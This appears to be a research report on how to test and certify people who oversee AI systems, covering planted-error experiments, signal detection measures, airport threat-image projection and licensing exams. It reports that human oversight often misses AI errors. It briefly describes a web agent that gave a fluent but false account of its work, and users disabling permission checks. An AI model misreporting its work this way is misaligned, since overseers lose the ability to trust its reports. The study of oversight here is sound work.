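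Examiners can choose each set of cases so that it has the same number of errors of each kind and similar catch rates in trials. They can also set a pass mark for each case, by Angoff or regression, and add these up, so that a harder set gets a lower total. The number of stations a candidate must pass also needs to vary with difficulty, and *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* (Homer, 2023) describes ways to do this. The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) uses a "dynamic standard" of this type in its licensing exam for doctors who qualified abroad, and a GMC report (2025) concludes that it has made the results more defensible.

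That exam also shows a limit of regression. It has 18 stations, but only about 36 candidates take each sitting, and the same examiner usually rates all of them at a station. An examiner who calls a good performance borderline will raise that station's pass mark for everyone in the sitting. *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency* treats this as separate from strict scoring, because it can make one sitting harder than another even with the same stations.

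Small operator exams will have this problem too. Examiners can partly solve it by including a few of the same cases in every sitting and comparing how candidates do on them. If candidates in March catch the errors in the shared cases as often as those in February did, but miss more of the errors in the new cases, the new cases are probably harder, and the examiner should lower the pass mark instead of failing more people.

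## Experiments in which people oversee an AI that has been made to err

Operators who catch 90% of errors may be rare. When researchers plant mistakes in an AI's output, people often catch fewer than half of them. The share they catch depends heavily on the kind of mistake, the screen and what they saw a few minutes earlier.

### A scenario test with a comparison group

The researchers in these experiments mix known errors with correct outputs and log each decision, much as an examiner would. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code failed a visible check, and in two its code passed the check but contained a defect. The order varied between participants so that no kind of task always came last, when people were tired.

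An experimenter compares groups or conditions, so a rough score for each person does little harm because the errors average out. An examiner has to decide about one person and can't rely on that averaging.

These experiments usually limit the time or the number of cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They planted no errors, so they couldn't count how many errors participants missed. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's weak points. An examiner who sets such a tight limit is partly testing how well candidates choose what to skip, and should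 tell them so.

There is less evidence on how time pressure affects the catch rate. In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so a longer limit might not have helped the people who missed the defect. Testing this would require giving the same errors to two groups with different time limits.

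### Two operators who catch the same share of errors

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. Psychologists have long used this theory to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output. *Sensitivity* is how well an operator tells wrong outputs from right ones, and *response bias* is how inclined the operator is to intervene.

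In the standard model, each output strikes the operator as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. She intervenes whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct outputs, we can calculate both measures from the hit rate H (the share of wrong outputs that she stops) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of correct outputs that she stops):

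sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.842. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to intervene, and a negative c means she intervenes readily.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Response bias c |
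|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Operator B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

These two operators would get the same score on an exam that counted only catches, but B catches 80% of errors partly because he stops a lot of outputs. If he required enough evidence before intervening to bring his false alarm rate down to 5% as well, he would catch only 39% of errors.

Suppose an employer requires operators to catch at least 80% of errors with no more than 10% false alarms. A passes and B fails. Telling B to intervene less readily won't help him pass, because at 10% false alarms he would catch only 53% of errors. He has to get better at recognising them. If the employer required 85% caught, A would fail too, but she could pass by intervening a little more readily, because at 10% false alarms she would catch 89%.

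A certificate therefore needs both limits, as in the complaint exam, and the examiner can use d′ and c to tell unsuccessful candidates what to work on. The right maximum depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A company might tolerate B's 30% false-alarm rate if he only puts complaints on hold for an hour, but not if he stops driverless taxis in traffic.

Yan's approvers blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the required ones. As a group, they had a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66, so they were quite reluctant to intervene. If the signal detection model fits, they could have blocked 80% of the overreaching actions by refusing about 17% of the required ones. Some of their misses therefore came from a high threshold, and an employer could reduce those just by telling people that an unnecessary refusal is acceptable.

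d′ is too unstable to use for a single candidate in a short exam. In the complaint exam, someone who catches four of the five planted errors and raises two false alarms has a d′ of about 2.2, after a standard correction for small counts. One more catch would raise it to about 2.9, an increase of more than half the difference between A and B. With so few planted errors, the certificate should give the plain counts.

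### Bad advice, good advice and no advice

Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and others later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades came from a newly developed AI product, but there was no real AI. To establish the system's credibility, the suggestions were always right on the first ten mammograms, which the radiologists read before the 40 test cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, only slightly above that of inexperienced readers.

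An examiner can, and probably should, copy the opening run of correct outputs, because operators usually see a system behave well before it fails. It is hard to tell how far the wrong suggestions misled the radiologists, because the figures compare cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, so the drop also includes the loss of useful help. Some radiologists might also have been wrong without the AI, like most of the lung pathologists who matched its errors.

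In a recent trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Some, chosen at random, received error-free suggestions, while the others received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no group without AI, so again we can't tell how much of the difference came from harmful advice and how much from the help that the first group received.

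About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The rest did not see its bad advice, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average across all participants. Similarly, an exam cannot reveal automation bias in a candidate who ignores the AI. If using the AI is part of the job, the exam needs some cases in which the AI is right and the candidate would struggle without it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

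People can also trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's view and their own as independent, although both may rest on the same scan. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people again responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident.

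These findings are compatible with automation bias, because a person can undervalue an AI's advice in most cases and still stop looking carefully when its answer sounds confident.

### Which errors get through

The coding study used six silent defects, and the share of people who fixed each one ranged from 8% to 75%. This range surprised the researchers because they had seen no sign of it in their pilot. An examiner who judges difficulty by reading the cases could easily misjudge it too.

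In the easiest task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily show this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with the 71 silent defects:

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
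|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to look over its own work. A rubric based on these steps would be more useful than one that gives points for "verifies the output". In the charger case, opening the photo is a relevant check, whereas asking the agent whether it is sure about the priority is a generic one.

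In five tasks, participants had the revealing evidence in front of them but didn't understand what it meant. An examiner who gave full marks for opening the right document would credit these participants with catching the error.

The direction of an error also matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one exercise that had been graded 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the grade at random to either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the exercise's five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the given grade was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the given grade was too generous.

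Teachers who thought an AI had given the harsh grade ended up 1.58 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought a colleague had given it. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. Perhaps teachers see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence, which is how Goulas and colleagues interpret the teachers' answers to later questions.

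Teachers corrected the grade surprisingly little under either label. Leaving it at 5 would have put them 3 points from the fair grade, and even with a list of right and wrong answers, they remained 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average. They were generally reluctant to move far from the grade already there, and the AI label made them slightly more so.

A scenario test should therefore include planted errors in both directions. The complaint exam should include a harmless complaint that the agent has marked urgent as well as hazards marked low priority. Changing an output should not be enough to count as a catch. A teacher who raises the grade from 5 to 6 when the student earned an 8 has intervened but left most of the error in place.

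People miss some errors because the agent's account of its work sounds reasonable. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a technology firm supervised a web-browsing agent that made its own mistakes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it, although the browser showed only two. On a question about the savings from annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent's process was reasonable.

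The second study also compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements. With 12 participants, the ranking is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations seem to help when they give the operator something to check. A good planted error would therefore come with a fluent explanation that the underlying record contradicts, such as a false claim to have alerted the safety team.

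### Whether warnings and training help

Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and the obvious way to achieve this is to tell them about it. None of these experiments tested such a warning by randomly assigning some participants to receive it and others not to. The limited evidence available suggests that general warnings have little effect.

The best evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly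 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair AI group that relying on theirs would not.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Without an AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women.

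Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not obeying it blindly. They also had a financial reason to ignore the warning, because the researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An examiner who wants to test whether operators resist discriminatory advice must tell them beforehand whether fairness or performance takes priority.

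Such a test also needs a different kind of answer key, because choosing a man over a woman once proves nothing and can't be scored as a hit or a miss. Langer and colleagues, in their paper on compliance testing, point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. An examiner could show the same two applications twice, far apart in the session, with the applicants' genders swapped the second time. If a candidate follows the AI in choosing the man both times, the examiner can score that pair of choices.

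Human oversight can also make a good system worse. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants partly overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues among the evidence that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases. An exam for these jobs should therefore include fair recommendations that a prejudiced candidate would be tempted to reject.

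Other general warnings had similarly weak results. The programmers in the coding study knew from the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, yet they missed most of the silent defects. In *Confirmation Bias*, evaluators knew that a model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and the simple checking procedures the researchers tried gave no overall advantage.

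Training doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. All 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial couldn't measure this because no untrained doctors took part. At the least, employers should not accept a course certificate as proof that someone resists bad advice.

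Warnings about a particular case look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group was shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which resembled a general warning. For each case, this group also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers had calculated from the ratings of three other language models. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

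The trial doesn't separate the effects of the two parts, but the traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it shows the doctor where to look. It also changes what an exam measures, because a candidate can do well by checking only the red cases. If candidates will have the light at work, the exam should include it, along with a few errors that it wrongly shows as green.

Failing may teach people more than a warning does. The programmers fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. One said that the poor result made him suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, because no group went without feedback.

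The effect of seeing the agent fail may be short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the real difference could be much smaller. Even so, an examiner should avoid giving the charger case to one candidate right after a visible failure and to another after half an hour without one.

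### The person or the screen

A certificate makes sense only if some people are reliably better overseers than others. In the experiments, knowledge of the subject helped. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades better than inexperienced ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Less experienced people may therefore benefit most from an AI but also be the most affected by its errors.

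Familiarity with AI is a poor guide to how well someone will oversee it. Programmers who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing defects than those who rarely did. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who rated their own technological skills highly and no significant effect on the others, though the difference between the two groups is uncertain. Employers may therefore choose badly if they pick the most enthusiastic AI user to supervise an agent.

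Differences between groups don't show that an individual's score would stay the same from one error to the next. Testing that requires giving the same person several errors. The coding study allows a rough check, because each programmer met two silent defects, one in each round. The published totals imply that of the 35 people with two usable results, six fixed both defects, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If all the programmers had been equally likely to fix the defect in a given round, we would expect about five, 18 and 12.

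The actual numbers are hardly different. The correlation between a person's two results is about 0.11. If that figure were right, an exam would need more than 30 silent defects to reach a reliability of 0.80. At participants' average pace, those tasks alone would take over four hours.

This calculation probably understates the differences between people, because a strong programmer who drew the hardest defect looked no better than a weak one. With 35 people, the true correlation could also be zero or well above 0.11. Still, the low estimate agrees with the case specificity that researchers have found in medical exams.

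Participants' own ratings also suggest that care varies from task to task. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than those who rated themselves lower. Asking a candidate whether she is careful would be useless, though asking which of her decisions she checked least might be informative.

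The same person's result can vary greatly with the situation. In the mammogram experiment, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and by 37 among very experienced ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the two groups' accuracy differed by 26 points. Changes to the screen have had smaller effects, such as the 7.6 points from the traffic light, but an employer can make them for everyone at once.

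So far, the experiments support certifying that someone knows a subject well enough to recognise errors in it. They don't yet show that vigilance is a stable trait that carries over between systems. A study could test this by giving the same operators two sets of planted errors, several weeks apart and on different screens, and checking whether the same people did best both times.

### Too many errors and too little work

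The share of wrong outputs in these experiments is far higher than most operators will see at work.

| Study or exam | Wrong outputs per person | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues' mammograms | 12 of the 40 test cases | 30% |
| Yan's agent actions | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| Trial of behavioural nudges | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 4 of 6, two of them silent | 67% |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 of 1 | 100% |
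| The complaint exam | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |

Researchers need many errors because each one costs them participants' time. But signal detection theory predicts that people who respond sensibly to rare errors will catch fewer of them, even if their sensitivity stays the same. The threshold that causes the least total harm is

c = ln[(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

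If a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, the best c for operator A, whose d′ is 2.49, depends on how common errors are. The complaint exam has seven correct outputs for every wrong one, so her best c is 0, and she would catch 89% of errors and raise false alarms on 11% of correct outputs. If only one output in 500 is wrong at work, her best c is 1.72, and she would catch 32% of errors. Her ability would be the same, but she would have learned at work that a suspicious-looking output is usually fine.

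Real people won't follow the formula exactly, but the direction of the effect is clear. The employer can counteract it by making clear how serious a miss is. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold gives a catch rate of 99% in the exam and 72% at work, with many more false alarms in both. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* makes a related economic argument that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI errs less often, so organisations that need oversight have to reward it explicitly. Measuring how far catch rates fall in practice would require planting errors in live work.

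The sessions are also short. A doctor with six cases or a teacher with one exercise has no time to get bored, while a complaint reviewer may handle more than 200 cases in a day. The decline Anthropic saw after 50 prompts would not appear in most of these experiments.

Most of the tasks also have clear answers. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, whereas real graders have to work out for themselves which answers are right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, criticises the empirical research on oversight for relying on mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. On borderline cases, operators might defer to the AI more because they are unsure, or less because they have to form their own view.

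Finally, the participants know that someone is watching, which can make them more careful or less. One programmer became suspicious after seeing his first results, while another said the tasks felt unimportant and so put in less effort. People taking an exam will also be suspicious, but they will try harder because they want the certificate, so they will probably catch more errors than these participants did.

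## Evidence from working life: planted cases, later performance and leaked examinations

Airports already use planted cases to test security officers during live work. While an officer checks X-ray images of hand luggage, the machine sometimes adds an image of a bomb or gun that isn't in the bag and records whether the officer notices. The records show how many planted cases a dependable score needs, and whether people who catch planted threats also catch real ones.

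### Fictional bombs in real luggage

The industry calls this *threat image projection*, but the principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million fictional threats. The target was to add a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who doesn't respond to a fictional threat in time gets a message that they missed it, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection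 data for assessing individual screener performance*.

The system records each response as a hit or a miss. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold need more training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

Planting threats is also meant to keep screeners alert, because real bombs are extremely rare. In the experiments that *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews, people found fewer targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms, as signal detection theory predicts. But they looked at fewer objects in each image, so part of the drop in detection came from less thorough searching. Radiologists have the same problem, since only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired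 basic research in medical image perception*.

Signal detection theory also gives a rough estimate of how much planting errors could help. On the earlier assumptions, operator A would catch only 32% of errors when one output in 500 is wrong. If her employer planted errors in another 3% of outputs, her best threshold would drop and she would catch about 74% of errors, including the same share of real ones if she couldn't tell them from the planted ones. Her false alarms would rise from about 0.2% to 3% of correct outputs. This assumes she minds missing a planted error as much as a real one, which depends on what her employer does about misses.

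### How many planted cases a score needs

Fictional threats vary in difficulty, and each screener gets a random selection of them. Buser and colleagues split each screener's results into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. Reliability rose with the number of images as the standard formula predicts, so they could calculate how many images each level of reliability required.

| Period | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
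|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 images | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 when a result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats in half a year, but in the last period 82% of screeners saw too few to reach 0.8.

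The requirement grew because screeners' hit rates rose towards 90% and above, so the screeners differed less from one another. Buser and colleagues can't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every object shown from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

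Based on the average figures, the five planted errors in the complaint exam would give a reliability of only 0.09, and 20 would give 0.27. An exam should be more reliable than that, because all candidates can face the same errors.

A live queue can supply many more cases. If a reviewer handles 200 complaints a day and 3% contain planted errors, she will see 214 planted cases in about 36 working days. That is quick enough to be useful, though an update to the agent could interrupt the count.

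### From fictional threats to real ones

The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 of these *covert tests* with the same screeners' results on fictional threats. Screeners found the real item 79% of the time. The odds of finding it were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation above average. The detection rate would be roughly 85% for such a screener, 79% for an average one and 72% for one a standard deviation below average.

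So the planted threats measure something relevant to the job, but the relationship is too weak to predict how one person will handle a particular bag. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

Screeners also caught a smaller share of the real items than of the fictional ones. One reason may be that some projected images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. An airport therefore can't assume that a screener who scores 90% will catch 90% of real threats, but it can still use the scores to compare screeners.

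Feedback that a bag contains no fictional threat may also lead a screener to conclude wrongly that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests, which teach screeners that a threat can be real. An employer who plants errors in an AI review queue would have to guard against the same mistake, because a reviewer who is told that an item was not a test should become more careful.

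### Planting errors in an AI review queue

Planted errors would test the complaint reviewer more realistically than any exam, because she would meet them after a hundred dull cases, with no particular reason to expect one. But planting them would put other people at greater risk than it does at an airport.

When a baggage scanner's software plants a test item, it changes only a picture, and the bag stays at the checkpoint. An AI output often triggers further action. If the employer secretly lowered the priority of a real complaint about an overheating charger and the reviewer missed the change, the customer could be hurt. Inserting an invented complaint from a fictitious customer would be much safer. The software must also intercept the reviewer's correct responses so that the product safety team doesn't investigate the invented complaint.

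Anthropic took a similar precaution in its study of 1,053 testers. It changed only the text of the approval prompt, so the dangerous command never ran, even if a tester approved it. The study shows how to plant an error safely, but it doesn't show what people catch at work, because the testers used a special test environment instead of working on their own projects.

An employer could test radiologists with old scans from patients whose diagnosis is known, and keep the resulting reports out of the medical records. A false grade on a current patient's scan would be hard to justify even if the software later corrected it, because the radiologist might already have formed the wrong opinion. Even a harmless fake request to the remote agent of a driverless taxi takes up the agent's time while a real vehicle may be waiting. The company could send fake requests only in quiet periods, but it would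 then learn nothing about how the agent performs under pressure.

Inserting some complete cases with verified correct outputs would also let an employer count false alarms, which is difficult when a reviewer changes a priority and nobody knows who was right. The airport's system couldn't count them properly because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid. Hofer and Schwaninger found dependable scores for checked luggage, where the system inserted complete images, but not for hand luggage, where it added threats to images of passengers' bags. High hit rates in the hand-luggage data may explain part of the difference.

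Employers should tell reviewers that planted cases exist, as the airport did, without revealing which ones they are. This is fairer than secret testing, and any extra vigilance it prompts is one of the benefits the employer wants. But reviewers will look for patterns, such as invented customers who never have a purchase history. If they learn to spot planted cases, their scores will rise while their handling of real errors stays the same.

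### What approval rates leave out

An employer who plants no errors can still count approvals. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier company figure of 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

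A 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that people often approve commands without checking them. If 99% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command is better evidence.

That experiment also shows how little a person may add behind an automatic check. Anthropic's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those (about 5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The errors that get past the software may be harder for people to catch too. If an operator works behind a filter, an examiner should plant errors that the filter misses, because a score on easier ones would overstate what the operator contributes.

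Many users have also reduced the number of permission prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. An exam for these operators should therefore test how they choose these settings.

The job is also changing. Since August 2026, Anthropic has made the automatic check the default for several groups of users. It returns control to the person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. These users will see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts will deserve suspicion, so an exam with 60 routine approvals would no longer match their work.

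### Exam scores and later complaints

Planted cases measure performance at work directly, but a certificate has to predict it, which the Ontario paramedic exam failed to do. A much larger Canadian study found that an exam for doctors was a better predictor. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who took the national clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the authorities had upheld 696 complaints against them.

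Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. Adjusted for sex, specialty, country of training and province, the bottom quarter's rate was 52% higher.

Other parts of the exam predicted complaints less well. The table shows the factor by which the complaint rate changed with a score two standard deviations lower, where 1 means no change.

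| Part of the licensing exams | Relative complaint rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: communication | 1.38 | 1.18–1.62 |
| Observed: taking a history and examining the patient | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |
| Observed: problem-solving | 1.02 | 0.88–1.19 |
| Written: clinical decisions | 1.51 | 1.25–1.84 |
| Written: multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.03–1.50 |

The best predictor was a written test. Its questions focused on the decisions in each case where doctors tend to make harmful errors, which may explain why it did better than the observed history-taking. Much of the time in a realistic simulation can evidently go to things that don't matter later. Designers of operator exams should start from the points where operators go wrong, even if some of those are easier to test on paper.

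Communication scores still helped predict complaints after adjustment for the clinical decision score from the written test. The bottom quarter for communication accounted for an extra 9.2% of complaints. The true relationship is probably stronger, because the exam assessed communication in only three or four cases and the communication score had a reliability of 0.25 to 0.50. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended 10 to 14 cases for a pass-fail decision.

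None of this would justify rejecting everyone with a low score. The 853 doctors in the bottom quarter had 236 upheld complaints between them, so at least 617 had none. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of bad practice, because a rude doctor may attract more of them than a polite one who misses a diagnosis.

### Why such studies are hard

People who fail a licensing exam normally never do the job, so nobody can find out whether they would have done it badly. Canada was a partial exception because the exam was new. Of the 230 doctors in the study who failed at the first attempt, 52 never passed but got a licence under transitional rules. The researchers couldn't trace 8.6% of all exam takers, and this group had lower scores on average.

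Serious errors are also rare. The 696 complaints came from 22,585 years of practice, and none led to the immediate loss of a licence. At the same rate, a company with 50 complaint reviewers would see one or two complaints a year, far too few to show whether its exam works.

The experiments with planted AI errors don't fill this gap, because none compared a person's catch rate with that person's later record at work. Planting errors in live work would make such a study much easier. An employer could let all candidates start work under a second reviewer, whatever their exam result, and keep the scores sealed. If each candidate were then given 200 planted errors over several weeks, the employer could compare their catch rates with their exam scores. It would learn how candidates who failed the exam perform without relying on them to protect customers. It could also find out whether the exam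 predicts performance at work before using it to refuse anyone a job.

### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

In 2004, the United States introduced an exam similar to Canada's, called Step 2 Clinical Skills, as part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Candidates spent a day with laypeople trained to play patients. According to the AAMC's *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*, it cost $1,300, and candidates could take it in only six places, so many also paid for flights and a hotel.

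Pass rates for 2018–19, from USMLE's *Performance Data*, show why students at American schools resented it:

| Candidates | Exams taken | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| US and Canadian MD schools, first attempt | 20,740 | 95% |
| US and Canadian MD schools, repeat | 1,170 | 87% |
| Schools elsewhere, first attempt | 10,648 | 77% |
| Schools elsewhere, repeat | 2,535 | 66% |

Lehman and Guercio (2013) argued in *The Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* that the exam was a poor return on investment and added little to the health system. Among first-time candidates from US and Canadian MD schools, 5% failed, and the group paid about $26,000 in fees for each failure. For graduates of schools elsewhere, the figure was about $5,700.

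Defenders of the national exam thought it made schools teach clinical skills properly. *Perceived Utility of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination* reports that course directors feared losing a common standard and protection for the public. Schools are also reluctant to fail their own students. *Can We Increase the Value and Decrease the Cost of Clinical Skills* (2018) opposed abolishing the exam but accepted that it needed more evidence of validity, better feedback and lower costs.

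Students may have passed only because the exam made them practise, which weakens the objection based on the high pass rate. But the pass mark for communication seems to have been low, since about 99% of candidates from US and Canadian schools passed that part. In the Canadian study, complaints rose steadily as communication scores fell, with no clear threshold, so failing only the bottom 1% could have prevented only a small share of complaints.

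The pandemic stopped the exam in March 2020. Its sponsors hoped to bring back an "appreciably better" version within 12 to 18 months, but USMLE (2021) announced in January 2021 that they had given up. Officials said in a podcast by USMLE (2021) that no single factor was decisive. They had considered an online exam but worried about connection failures, remote supervision and unequal access. An online exam would also have left out the physical examination of patients and saved little money, because a secure platform is expensive.

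An online exam would suit AI operators better, since many of them already work at a screen. The scenario bank would still cost money to maintain, and candidates will resent paying for it if nearly everyone passes and nobody can show that the exam predicts anything. An examining body should therefore start collecting evidence and giving useful feedback with the first group of candidates, before people begin to oppose the exam.

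Repeating the full exam every year would multiply the cost. Employers could instead use errors planted in operators' work for routine retesting, and have operators retake the exam when their results on those errors fall or the AI system changes substantially.

### The missile officers' perfect scores

In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly tests. Investigators had found test material on the officers' phones during an unrelated drug inquiry (Lowther, 2015, *A year later*). Four officers had passed on answers by text message and photograph. The tests covered messages about targeting and launching missiles (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*).

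The main account is the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Officers took three tests of about 30 questions each month. The pass mark was 90%, but they felt they had to score 100% every time. Some commanders used the scores alone to decide promotions. The general in charge said that none of the officers who cheated had needed the answers to pass.

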